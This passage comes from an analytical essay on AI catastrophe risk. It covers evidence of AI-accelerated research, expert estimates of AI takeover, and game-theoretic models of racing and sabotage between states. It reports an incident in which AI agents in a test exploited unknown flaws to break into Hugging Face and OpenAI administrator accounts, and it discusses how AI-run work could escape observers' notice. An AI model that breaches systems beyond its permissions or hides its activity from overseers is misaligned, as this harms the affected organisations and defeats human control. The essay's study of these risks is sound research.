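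METR's larger study, published the same day, covered the period to October. Its central estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in charge and used the models mostly as assistants.

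There are good reasons to be cautious about this number. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the gain may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look better than it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder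 to check, and said of AI's contribution that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Some of the best evidence on whether a recursion is near is therefore unavailable because of competition between companies.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic changed its position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two judgements are compatible, but outsiders cannot easily test one based on forecasts, and in the filing Anthropic does not name the future models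 or say how much acceleration it expects. It also admits there that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

None of this is a recursion, since humans still direct the work, and the speedup is about twofold where Hendrycks and colleagues imagined tenfold. Their figures implied that research speed rises roughly as labour to the power of 0.27. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true of everyone, a 1.9-fold speedup would imply a power of about 0.26, close to the earlier figure. The match may well be a coincidence, because staff reported their own productivity in informal polls and the benchmark trend covers a year in which most of the work used weaker models. Still, it does not support the idea that a small gain in productivity would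 set off an explosion.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, draws a more alarming conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, and calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The acceleration might not compound, since the easiest parts of research to automate tend to come first. METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but its analysis of them is among the redacted material. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one well-informed researcher had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A larger speedup than expected is a reason to take short timelines more seriously, but not to adopt the naive one.

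### What researchers estimate, and what sceptics reply

Published estimates of catastrophe refer to different events. Christiano's "coin flip", from lectures in November 2026, refers to AI takeover, in which AI systems control Earth as humans do now and nobody could effectively stop them. He thinks the risk is high within three years and sees some risk within six to twelve months. He hopes the real probability is much lower than even, because he does not expect developers to build AI in the fastest and easiest way, but he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high with realistic policy responses. He adds that no such number is based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events.

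Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. That is a narrower event than a takeover, over a longer period, so he and Christiano may disagree less than it appears from their figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a vast loss of control, but most people would survive it. Hendrycks's estimate of about 50-50 covers a broader range of outcomes than any of these.

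These people are well informed, and some have seen evidence the public has not. They are also a selected group, because people who think the danger is great are more likely to work on it. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His resignation is good evidence that he believes this, but only weak evidence of how large the risk is.

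The best-known sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, at a pace set by how fast people and organisations can adapt. They distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system can do great harm only if people give it access and authority, and that people can limit both without first making its aims match ours. Monitoring, fail-safes and strict access limits already constrain other machines in this way. They also distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy.

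The July incident partly supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict OpenAI's finding that its ordinary product protections would have sharply reduced the dangerous behaviour. However, the agents gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face and to the administrator accounts at OpenAI by chaining together software flaws that their overseers did not know about. The distinction between capability and power is weaker when the capability is hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security would restore the distinction, and so far nothing has refuted them. But that security would have to hold against models that improve every few months, at companies that sometimes leave protections off.

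The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led with a large international group of experts, describes experts as divided, with views on loss of control ranging from implausible to likely, and gives no estimate of its own. It found that AI systems of the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to cause a serious loss of control. The report came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face incident. The incident should shift that judgement on abilities somewhat, but it has less bearing on whether AIs will come to want control.

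### Terrorism

The most direct evidence on biological weapons is a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

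With groups of about 76 people, these percentages come to four successes against five. A trial with so few successes could have missed a substantial effect in either direction, and the group with AI did somewhat better in four of the five tasks. The result is evidence against the claim that a 2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do, or how much AI might help people who already have some training, which is closer to the case *Superintelligence Strategy* warns about, a group that lacks only an expert.

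Developers have become more worried since. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with such weapons, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it relied mostly on tests and expert opinion because nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment.

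The evidence on cyberattack is firmer. OpenAI said in August that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework, and *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed in September that Astra had reached that level. Agents had already shown some of this skill in July, when they found and used several previously unknown software flaws. The skill matters for both terrorism and loss of control, because an agent that can break into a company's servers to improve its test score could do the same for a criminal. OpenAI expects people to use such capabilities deliberately as they spread.

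### State rivalry

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said it had detected a group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions in each attack. The attackers got into only a small number of their targets, and Claude's reports sometimes included credentials that did not work.

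The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, presents global dominance in AI as a national goal. According to The Indian Express, President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown.

This is good evidence that the rivalry exists and that governments feel its pressure, but weak evidence that a strategic monopoly is within reach. Stealing data from a few companies, even with AI doing most of the labour, is the kind of thing states have long done to each other. Political language about winning is also easy to produce, and may be aimed at voters or investors more than at generals. The danger that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes depends on capabilities that no state has shown.

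### How far the evidence supports a ranking

The evidence favours ranking loss of control first by expected harm, mainly because its worst case is so much worse. If terrorists with AI had an even chance of causing a pandemic that killed 100 million people, which is a pessimistic assumption, the expected toll would be 50 million. A 5 percent chance that AI rivalry led to a war that killed a billion people would have the same expected toll. A loss of control that killed everyone would match that toll at a probability of about 0.6 percent (50 million divided by 8 billion). Hubinger's estimate is more than fifteen times that probability. Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably put the probability below 0.6 percent, and nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 rules this out.

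I would not put much weight on the exact figures, but they show where the disagreement lies.

The ranking of the risks by size depends on a judgement about whether the chance of extinction is above or below about one percent. Evidence since 2025 has moved that judgement upwards but has not settled it.

Rivalry is harder to rank because it also makes loss of control more likely. If two states rush their AI projects and one loses control of its system, it is unclear whether to count the result under rivalry or loss of control.

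The evidence on timing is more mixed. State espionage with AI came first, in 2025, and the first large loss of control followed in July 2026. The evidence on biology lags behind both. But these harms were limited, and the catastrophic versions could arrive in a different order. METR's measurements make an early intelligence recursion more likely than it seemed when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the strategy, which is the best reason to think there may be little time to deal with loss of control.

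None of the incidents so far did lasting harm, but that does not rule out a high risk of catastrophe in future ones. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in N trials, any rate up to about 3/N per trial is consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence. For the 80 cases in California's lawsuit, that allows a chance of catastrophe of nearly 4 percent in each. At that rate, another 80 cases would bring at least one catastrophe with a probability of about 95 percent. A rate of zero is also consistent with the record. Counting more episodes does not help much, since a larger N lowers the maximum rate but also implies more episodes to come.

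Even this assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, and they probably won't. Each incident will be more dangerous because agents will be more capable, but less likely because companies will have learned from earlier failures. The record also includes only the cases that somebody noticed. It would omit an agent that hid its activity well, or a failure that better safeguards prevented without anyone noticing.

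There is the least evidence on which risk should take priority when measures conflict, though the July incident offers one example. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with reduced safeguards to learn how dangerous its models would be in the wrong hands, and so what protections they needed before release. A test meant to guard against misuse led to a loss of control. OpenAI did not have to choose between the two aims, because it could have kept the test and added monitoring and better isolation, though this would have taken more money and time. Whether governments can avoid the choice as easily depends on the measure, and threatening to sabotage a rival's datacentres is a much blunter measure than running a test.

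## Why states would threaten sabotage, at low and high risk of losing control

Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to threaten a rival's datacentres because a rival close to building a superintelligence would endanger their survival whether or not it kept control of the AI. If the rival lost control, nothing would keep the AI inside the country that made it. If the rival kept control, it could use the AI to dominate other states. Those states would be safer if the project failed, and they can reach that conclusion without settling how likely a loss of control is.

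### What the dilemma assumes

Governments have considered this kind of prevention before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so these cases are better evidence that governments consider prevention than that they carry it out.

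A rival's promises would do little to reassure a state, because a state has to judge its rival by what that rival could do. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes.

The claim about a rival that keeps control is the weaker half of the dilemma. Hendrycks and colleagues apply it only if "the AI is powerful", and a project could stay under control and still deliver much less than a strategic monopoly. Their diagram of how an American crash programme might end includes a case where the United States outpaces China and keeps control but gets neither a superintelligence nor a superweapon, and Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

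Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons to doubt that the leader in AI would get a monopoly. The leader might need AI many steps ahead of its competitors' to overpower them, and competitors could steal its model weights, which no company can now protect against a determined state. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A government's motive to sabotage depends more on whether it believes a rival could get a monopoly than on whether a monopoly is possible.

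The dilemma is also weaker for allies. Britain or Japan has little reason to think that an American superintelligence would be used to subjugate it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that allies would still be gravely concerned about a recursion because a loss of control would threaten them too. But then nearly all of an ally's motive for threatening sabotage would have to come from the fear of losing control, and the ally would need some idea of how likely a loss of control is.

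### A payoff model

Hendrycks and colleagues do not put their argument into symbols, but a small model shows when it holds. The quantities are:

- p, the chance that a project loses control of its AI
- w, the chance that a project which keeps control gains a strategic monopoly
- L, the loss to everyone if control is lost
- D, the loss to a state that its rival comes to dominate
- V, the winner's gain from a monopoly
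- S, the cost of sabotage to the saboteur, including the risk of retaliation and war

If sabotage works, which is a large assumption, the threatened state does better to attack than to stand by when

pL + (1 − p)wD > S.

A state with no competitor, and no fear of sabotage, does better to build the superintelligence than to hold back when

(1 − p)wV > pL.

The left side of the sabotage condition is a weighted average of L and wD, so it can never be smaller than the lower of the two. If both L and wD are larger than S, sabotage is better than standing by for any value of p, so the state does not need to estimate the risk of losing control. If the prospect of domination alone does not justify sabotage, the state does need that estimate.

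Suppose L = 100, D = 60, V = 40, w = 0.5 and S = 40. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured any of these quantities. If the threatened state stands by, its expected loss is 100p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 70p, which exceeds S when p is above about 0.14. The lone builder's expected gain from racing is 20(1 − p) and its expected loss is 100p, so the loss exceeds the gain when p is above about 0.17.

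If D is instead 100, domination is as bad as a loss of control. The expected loss from standing by is then at least 50 even if p is zero, and sabotage is the better choice at every p.

A higher p strengthens the motive to sabotage. With D = 60, the expected loss from standing by is 40.5 when p is 0.15 and 65 when p is 0.5. But a government that put p at 0.5 for its own project would expect to gain 10 and lose 50 by building a superintelligence, so nobody would have to deter it. If both governments share an estimate of p, the threat changes behaviour only when p is between 0.14 and 0.17. Below that range the rival would tolerate the project, and above it neither government would start one. With D = 100, the threat changes behaviour at every p up to 0.17. So between governments that agree about the risk, deterrence is most useful when they think loss of control is fairly unlikely, and the motive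 to sabotage comes mostly from fear of domination.

The choice depends heavily on how much a state would lose by sabotage. At S = 10, sabotage is better than standing by at every p, even with D = 60, because the prospect of domination alone amounts to a loss of 30. This is a good reason for *Superintelligence Strategy*'s recommendation that states improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack so that they do not have to use missiles.

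The model's least realistic feature is probably that it treats p and w as separate. A race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that, if this is true, a loss of control would be both worse and more likely. It would be worse because an AI that could overpower every army could also overpower its maker's army. It would be more likely because a state could pull that far ahead only if its AI improved very quickly. With slower progress, rivals would catch up or intervene in time. Such fast improvement would most likely come from an intelligence recursion, which would leave little time to improve methods of control.

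Katzke and Futerman don't say how likely a loss of control is, only how that likelihood changes with the size of the prize. In the example, raising w from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the risk limit for a lone racer from 0.17 to 0.26. But the speed that made a monopoly so much more likely might also push the risk of losing control past the new limit. A government that expects a safe project to give it a near-certain monopoly is probably being inconsistent.

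### A rival who races regardless

The limit of 0.17 applies to a state with no competitor. The calculation changes if a rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, because holding back no longer avoids the danger.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese military dominance, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, accepting a 10 percent risk to everyone to avoid a 20 percent risk to itself. Under these assumptions, an agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would make restraint the better choice.

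The payoff model gives a similar result. Suppose the rival races whatever happens, and a state can stand aside, race too, or sabotage the rival's project. If it races too, assume that each project has its own independent chance p of losing control, and that each is equally likely to come first if neither does. The expected cost of each option, with D = 60 and S = 40, is then:

| Chance of losing control in each project (p) | Stand aside | Race too | Sabotage |
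|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34 | 14 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 37 | 23 | 40 |
| 0.20 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.30 | 51 | 53 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 65 | 76 | 40 |

Racing is better than standing aside until p, each project's chance of losing control, reaches about 0.26, whereas a lone state would stop at 0.17. At that point the chance that at least one of the two racing projects loses control is about 46 percent.

This is the reasoning behind "Better dead than Red", the Cold War slogan that Hendrycks and colleagues fear officials will apply to AI. In the model, the slogan means that D is as large as L. With D = 100, racing is better than standing aside until p reaches about 0.41, and two states that both raced at that limit would run a joint risk of about 65 percent. Arthur Compton, whose safety threshold for the first atomic test Hendrycks and colleagues admire, held the opposite view. Katzke and Futerman quote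 him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". With D = 10, the limit on p would drop to about 0.12.

The dilemma shows that a threatened state would prefer its rival's project to fail, but not that the state would choose sabotage over a race of its own. As the table shows, that choice depends on p. When p is low, the best response to a racing rival is to race as well, and sabotage only becomes the best response when p reaches about 0.21. Katzke and Futerman make a related point when they list the conditions under which an American project could avoid a serious risk of war. One is that China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary, which would require a dangerously close race.

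This conclusion depends on sabotage bringing large losses to the state that carries it out. With S = 10, a state is better off sabotaging than racing whenever p is above about 0.03. Many states also cannot race. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The original argument is stronger for such a state, since its only alternative to an attack is standing aside.

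Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about races that are already under way. In his model, players choose when to deploy an AI that might cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so it cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters neither player, and it widens the "suicide region", Tan's term for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. He predicts that smaller disasters would not deter them either, because the winner would still take everything.

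The same cancellation occurs in the payoff model if racing adds nothing to the total risk. With D = 60, joining the race then improves a state's position by 25(1 − p), whatever the value of L. But if a second project brings its own risk, as in the table, L stays in the comparison and a high enough p makes the state hold back. A state that can sabotage its rival can also remove the danger instead of sharing it. Tan proposes holding developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's gains. Sharing the gains could work between states, at least in principle. Liability is harder because no court could make a superpower pay, and Tan accepts that nobody could enforce it after an extinction.

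### Prisoner's dilemmas and problems of trust

People who think a race is inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. In a trust dilemma, also called Stag Hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will and otherwise to defect. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner will hunt rabbits alone instead. Kluth hopes that the United States and China could learn to play this game. Reassurance may be enough to produce cooperation in a trust dilemma, while a prisoner's dilemma requires some outside force, such as a threat, to change the payoffs.

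Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes their model. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning, so each team has a reason to cut, and this pushes the others to cut too. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

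With two evenly matched teams and safety at 0.8, each expects a payoff of 0.8 if there is no enmity and 0.4 if enmity is total. At total enmity, losing is worth as much as disaster. "Better dead than Red" is the most hostile case the model allows, and Compton's view that a disaster would be much worse than defeat doesn't fit that case. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's progress, because close competitors who can see each other cut more corners. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends more transparency. That makes sense for deterrence if states use what they learn to stop dangerous projects, but it could increase the danger if they use it only to race.

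Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing assume, then change two of its payoffs. In the original game, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They first lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing increases several independent risks, including nuclear war and AI takeover. They then lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning might not bring a monopoly. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

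This is true only in the strict sense. With the final numbers, racing is as good as holding back when the rival holds back (3 against 3), and better when the rival races (1 against 0), so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Restraint becomes attractive only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do think cooperation brings further benefits. They also argue that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and that no full race had begun when they wrote. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. But they mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, though they don't include this in their numbers. If a mutual race were worth less than 0, a state would do better to hold back even against a rival that raced.

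Katzke and Futerman go further and treat the situation as a trust dilemma from the start. In their table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back. This threshold is low enough to make trust easy to achieve, mainly because of the 10, which reflects their view that a race is extremely dangerous. They say that their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred mutual restraint. The situation would still be a trust dilemma, but it would require much more trust. If mutual restraint were worth 3, for example, a state would need to be at least 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back.

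Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the choice between the two games as a matter of degree. In their model, two states each decide whether to pause or to race. A race carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and a pause carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe means a loss of C for each state, where C can be larger than 1. The model also varies the gap in ability between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence.

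If the states are equally able, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low, the formulas predict that both states race when C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, both pause if each trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is unsure of winning has less to gain from a sprint.

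In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader that would win 95 percent of the time on equal terms does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9. A cautious leader may therefore have to deter a reckless laggard, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly describes a state that is behind threatening one that is ahead.

The model's version of a pause is generous, since it removes the risk completely and still lets one of the two states win safely. A real pause might only delay the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see losing control as a worse outcome than they used to, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up. Most of their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's more recent slogan, "WHOEVER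 WINS AI, WINS!", although they think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

### When governments disagree about the risk

The worked example goes through the same stages as p rises. When p is below 0.17, each state would race even if its rival held back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.17 and 0.26, neither wants to race alone but each would race if the other did, so the game is a trust dilemma. Above 0.26, neither wants to race even if the other does.

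If a state considers defeat as bad as extinction ("better dead than Red", or D = 100), the trust dilemma extends from 0.17 to 0.41, and within that range the state needs more confidence in its rival before it will hold back. If p is 0.2, for example, it has to be about 78 percent sure that its rival will hold back, compared with about 55 percent when D is 60. It could therefore race because it doesn't trust its rival enough, even though it thinks the risk is too high to race alone.

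All of this assumes, as Roussel and colleagues do, that both governments use the same p. They leave differing beliefs to later work. Suppose American officials put the risk of losing control at 5 percent, Chinese officials put it at 30 percent, and D is 60. The Americans would race, since 5 percent is well under their limit. The Chinese would prefer sabotage (40) to standing aside (51) or racing (53). If both put the risk at 5 percent, both would race and neither would resort to sabotage. If both put it at 30 percent, neither would race. Sabotage that brings large losses to the state carrying it out is therefore most likely to be worth threatening when one government thinks loss of control is unlikely and its rival thinks it likely.

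Disagreement about the risk of losing control matters more when there are more than two states. A race starts if the most optimistic state able to build a superintelligence decides to try, and sabotage happens if the most pessimistic state able to attack decides to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point about sabotage, writing that a state can expect its project to be disabled if any rival thinks the risk is unacceptable. As more states acquire both abilities, the gap between the most optimistic and the most pessimistic can widen but not narrow.

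People who think loss of control is the dominant risk should therefore care about whom they persuade. Persuading the racing government removes its reason to race, but if only its rivals are persuaded, they have a stronger reason to attack. Sharing evidence about the risk between governments is safer in this respect than sharing evidence about who is ahead, because the latter can make a race more reckless in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors.

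But agreement may be hard to reach. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. The risk of losing control is even harder to measure. A threat based on fear of this risk works only if the racing government believes its rival is really afraid, and officials who put the risk at 5 percent may doubt that anyone would risk a war over it.

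## Whether threats of sabotage could prevent a loss of control

A government may want to stop a rival's AI project but be unable to do so in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the great powers do have the means, and that the threat of sabotage alone will deter a state from bidding for dominance. For someone mainly concerned with loss of control, the threat must also cover every project in which an AI might escape, including those run for profit or by a friendly country, and it must work before the escape.

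### The ladder and the default regime

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder with five rungs: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on datacentres, and wider hostilities that endanger things unrelated to AI. David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, gives two reasons to escalate one rung at a time. The target gets several chances to back down, and the attacker finds out whether a mild measure works before trying a harsher one.

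Abecassis also uses deterrence theory's distinction between denial, the threat to make an unwanted project fail, and punishment, the threat to leave its owner worse off even if it succeeds. The steps on the ladder are denial up to the strikes on datacentres and punishment at the top. Denial works much better against loss of control, because punishing a state can leave its AI running.

Superintelligence Strategy says that states seeking a monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion", which is what Hendrycks and colleagues mean when they call MAIM the default regime. thezvi finds this assumption strange. The threat deters only if its target believes that another major power takes superintelligence seriously and will try to stop the project, and that the attempt will either succeed or end in total war. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go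 far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, and thezvi considers superintelligence a much murkier threat than a bomb.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. They also assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI as American ones. This is a good answer to doubts about whether states would act, but it does not show that those building AI expect them to. By September 2025 they were calling the default "unstructured preemption", which they said their proposals would turn into stable deterrence. That is a weaker claim than the one in Superintelligence Strategy, because a state that attacks without warning might destroy a dangerous project but would not have discouraged anyone from starting it.

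The proposals are meant to provide the warning. Besides remote datacentres, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say which AI projects they would find intolerable, and they want AI-assisted inspections that could tell whether a datacentre is running a recursion or serving ordinary customers. States might also install joint off-switches, so that more than one government could halt a project. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

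### Whether a rival could see a recursion begin

Abecassis tests the regime against seven conditions. The unwanted action must be impossible without crossing a red line, and rivals must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The threatening state needs the means and the will to act. The loss it threatens must outweigh the gain, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits.

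Monitoring is the condition that has drawn the most detailed criticism. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), expects the powers to watch each other's chips, computing power and datacentres, but argues that these are unreliable signs of progress when advances come from new algorithms or better use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts and surprised senior officials in Washington. He adds that breakthroughs may come faster than spies can report them, and that the work is spread over many laboratories. Spying also raises tension, because people checking on a rival's progress can steal its methods. A state could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a national cloud-computing programme for a threat and attack it.

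The risk of losing control is even harder for an observer to judge. A state can estimate a project's size from its chips and electricity use, and size reveals a good deal about whether the state faces domination. But whether people still direct the research depends on how the laboratory works, which satellites can't show. The 10,000 AI researchers in Hendrycks and colleagues' example might well run on chips that the company had bought to serve customers. A commenter on thezvi's post thought that only chip factories and the first, very large stage of training were conspicuous enough to detect, and that several recent advances had come from later stages.

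Hendrycks and Khoja give two reasons to think a rival could detect a recursion and act in time. They argue that security at most laboratories is so lax that a well-resourced state can find out what happens inside, and that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce a superintelligence. The first argument is sound for as long as security stays bad, because a spy who can read a company's internal messages does not have to infer its activities from its power use. The second leaves less time than it seems to. At the tenfold speed that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a rival that took two months to notice a recursion and decide what to do would face a system about twenty months of ordinary progress ahead of where it was when the recursion began.

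AI developers may also be slow to notice. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff began to investigate eight days after their agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic admitted in its November filing that it had once recognised a significant acceleration in its own research only afterwards. To notice in time, a foreign intelligence service would have to see more than the staff with full access to the logs, or intercept their alarms as soon as they went off.

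A state watching a rival's AI work would also have to understand what it saw. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might be caught unprepared. He expects China to have time to react if AI takes months or years to pull ahead. If progress were slower than that, perhaps no state would gain a decisive lead, and China would have less to fear from American dominance. Slower progress is reassuring about rivalry but much less so about control, because a laboratory could still lose control of its AI even if progress were too slow to give its country a lead.

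### Whether there is a line to cross

Hendrycks and Khoja do name a red line, writing that disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is engineering the next generation with full autonomy. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. An AI that writes software on its own is acceptable, but it is only a short step from one that can disable a nuclear arsenal. Observers also cannot simply watch for the abilities that make a recursion possible, because AI improves in broad ways that developers struggle to predict, and a model can gain abilities after training.

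Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast progress towards superintelligence with a nuclear launch, which nobody can mistake for anything else. A state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic called salami slicing. They also find that seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, from visible attacks to near-certain retaliation, are missing or doubtful in MAIM. Most of these features concern a state's ability to strike back, which matters little to a regime built on preemption. The lack of a clear line is a more serious objection, because a state has to decide when to sabotage a rival's project.

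Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines often deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Courts also enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has announced what exactly would get a jet shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen.

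In all of these cases, the people involved know roughly how close they are to crossing the line. A pilot knows that he is approaching a border, and nobody drifts into attacking a power grid by accident. But a laboratory could pass from AI that helps researchers to AI that directs the research without anyone deciding on the change. One tired employee who approved every proposal without understanding it would keep the project just short of "fully autonomous", and the risk of losing control would hardly be lower. Restraint is also easier in Hendrycks and Khoja's examples, because a state gives up very little by leaving the American grid alone but may think that forgoing an intelligence recursion means giving up dominance for the century.

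Recursion is a sensible line to draw against a monopoly because it is the most likely way for one state to pull far ahead. That line covers less of the danger of losing control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without recursion, during a test that OpenAI regarded as routine. Someone could also unleash a dangerous agent without recursion, and control could erode without it. Deterrence can discourage a government from taking a gamble it recognises, but it cannot prevent an accident the government does not expect.

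### What sabotage would achieve

The critics mostly doubt that sabotage would stop a determined project. Abecassis argues that developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier version after an attack, so an attack would only delay them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and progress slowed but never stopped, though he admits the sample is small. thezvi expects sabotage by insiders to get harder as AIs take over more of the work and the checking, and asks what a few months of delay would achieve.

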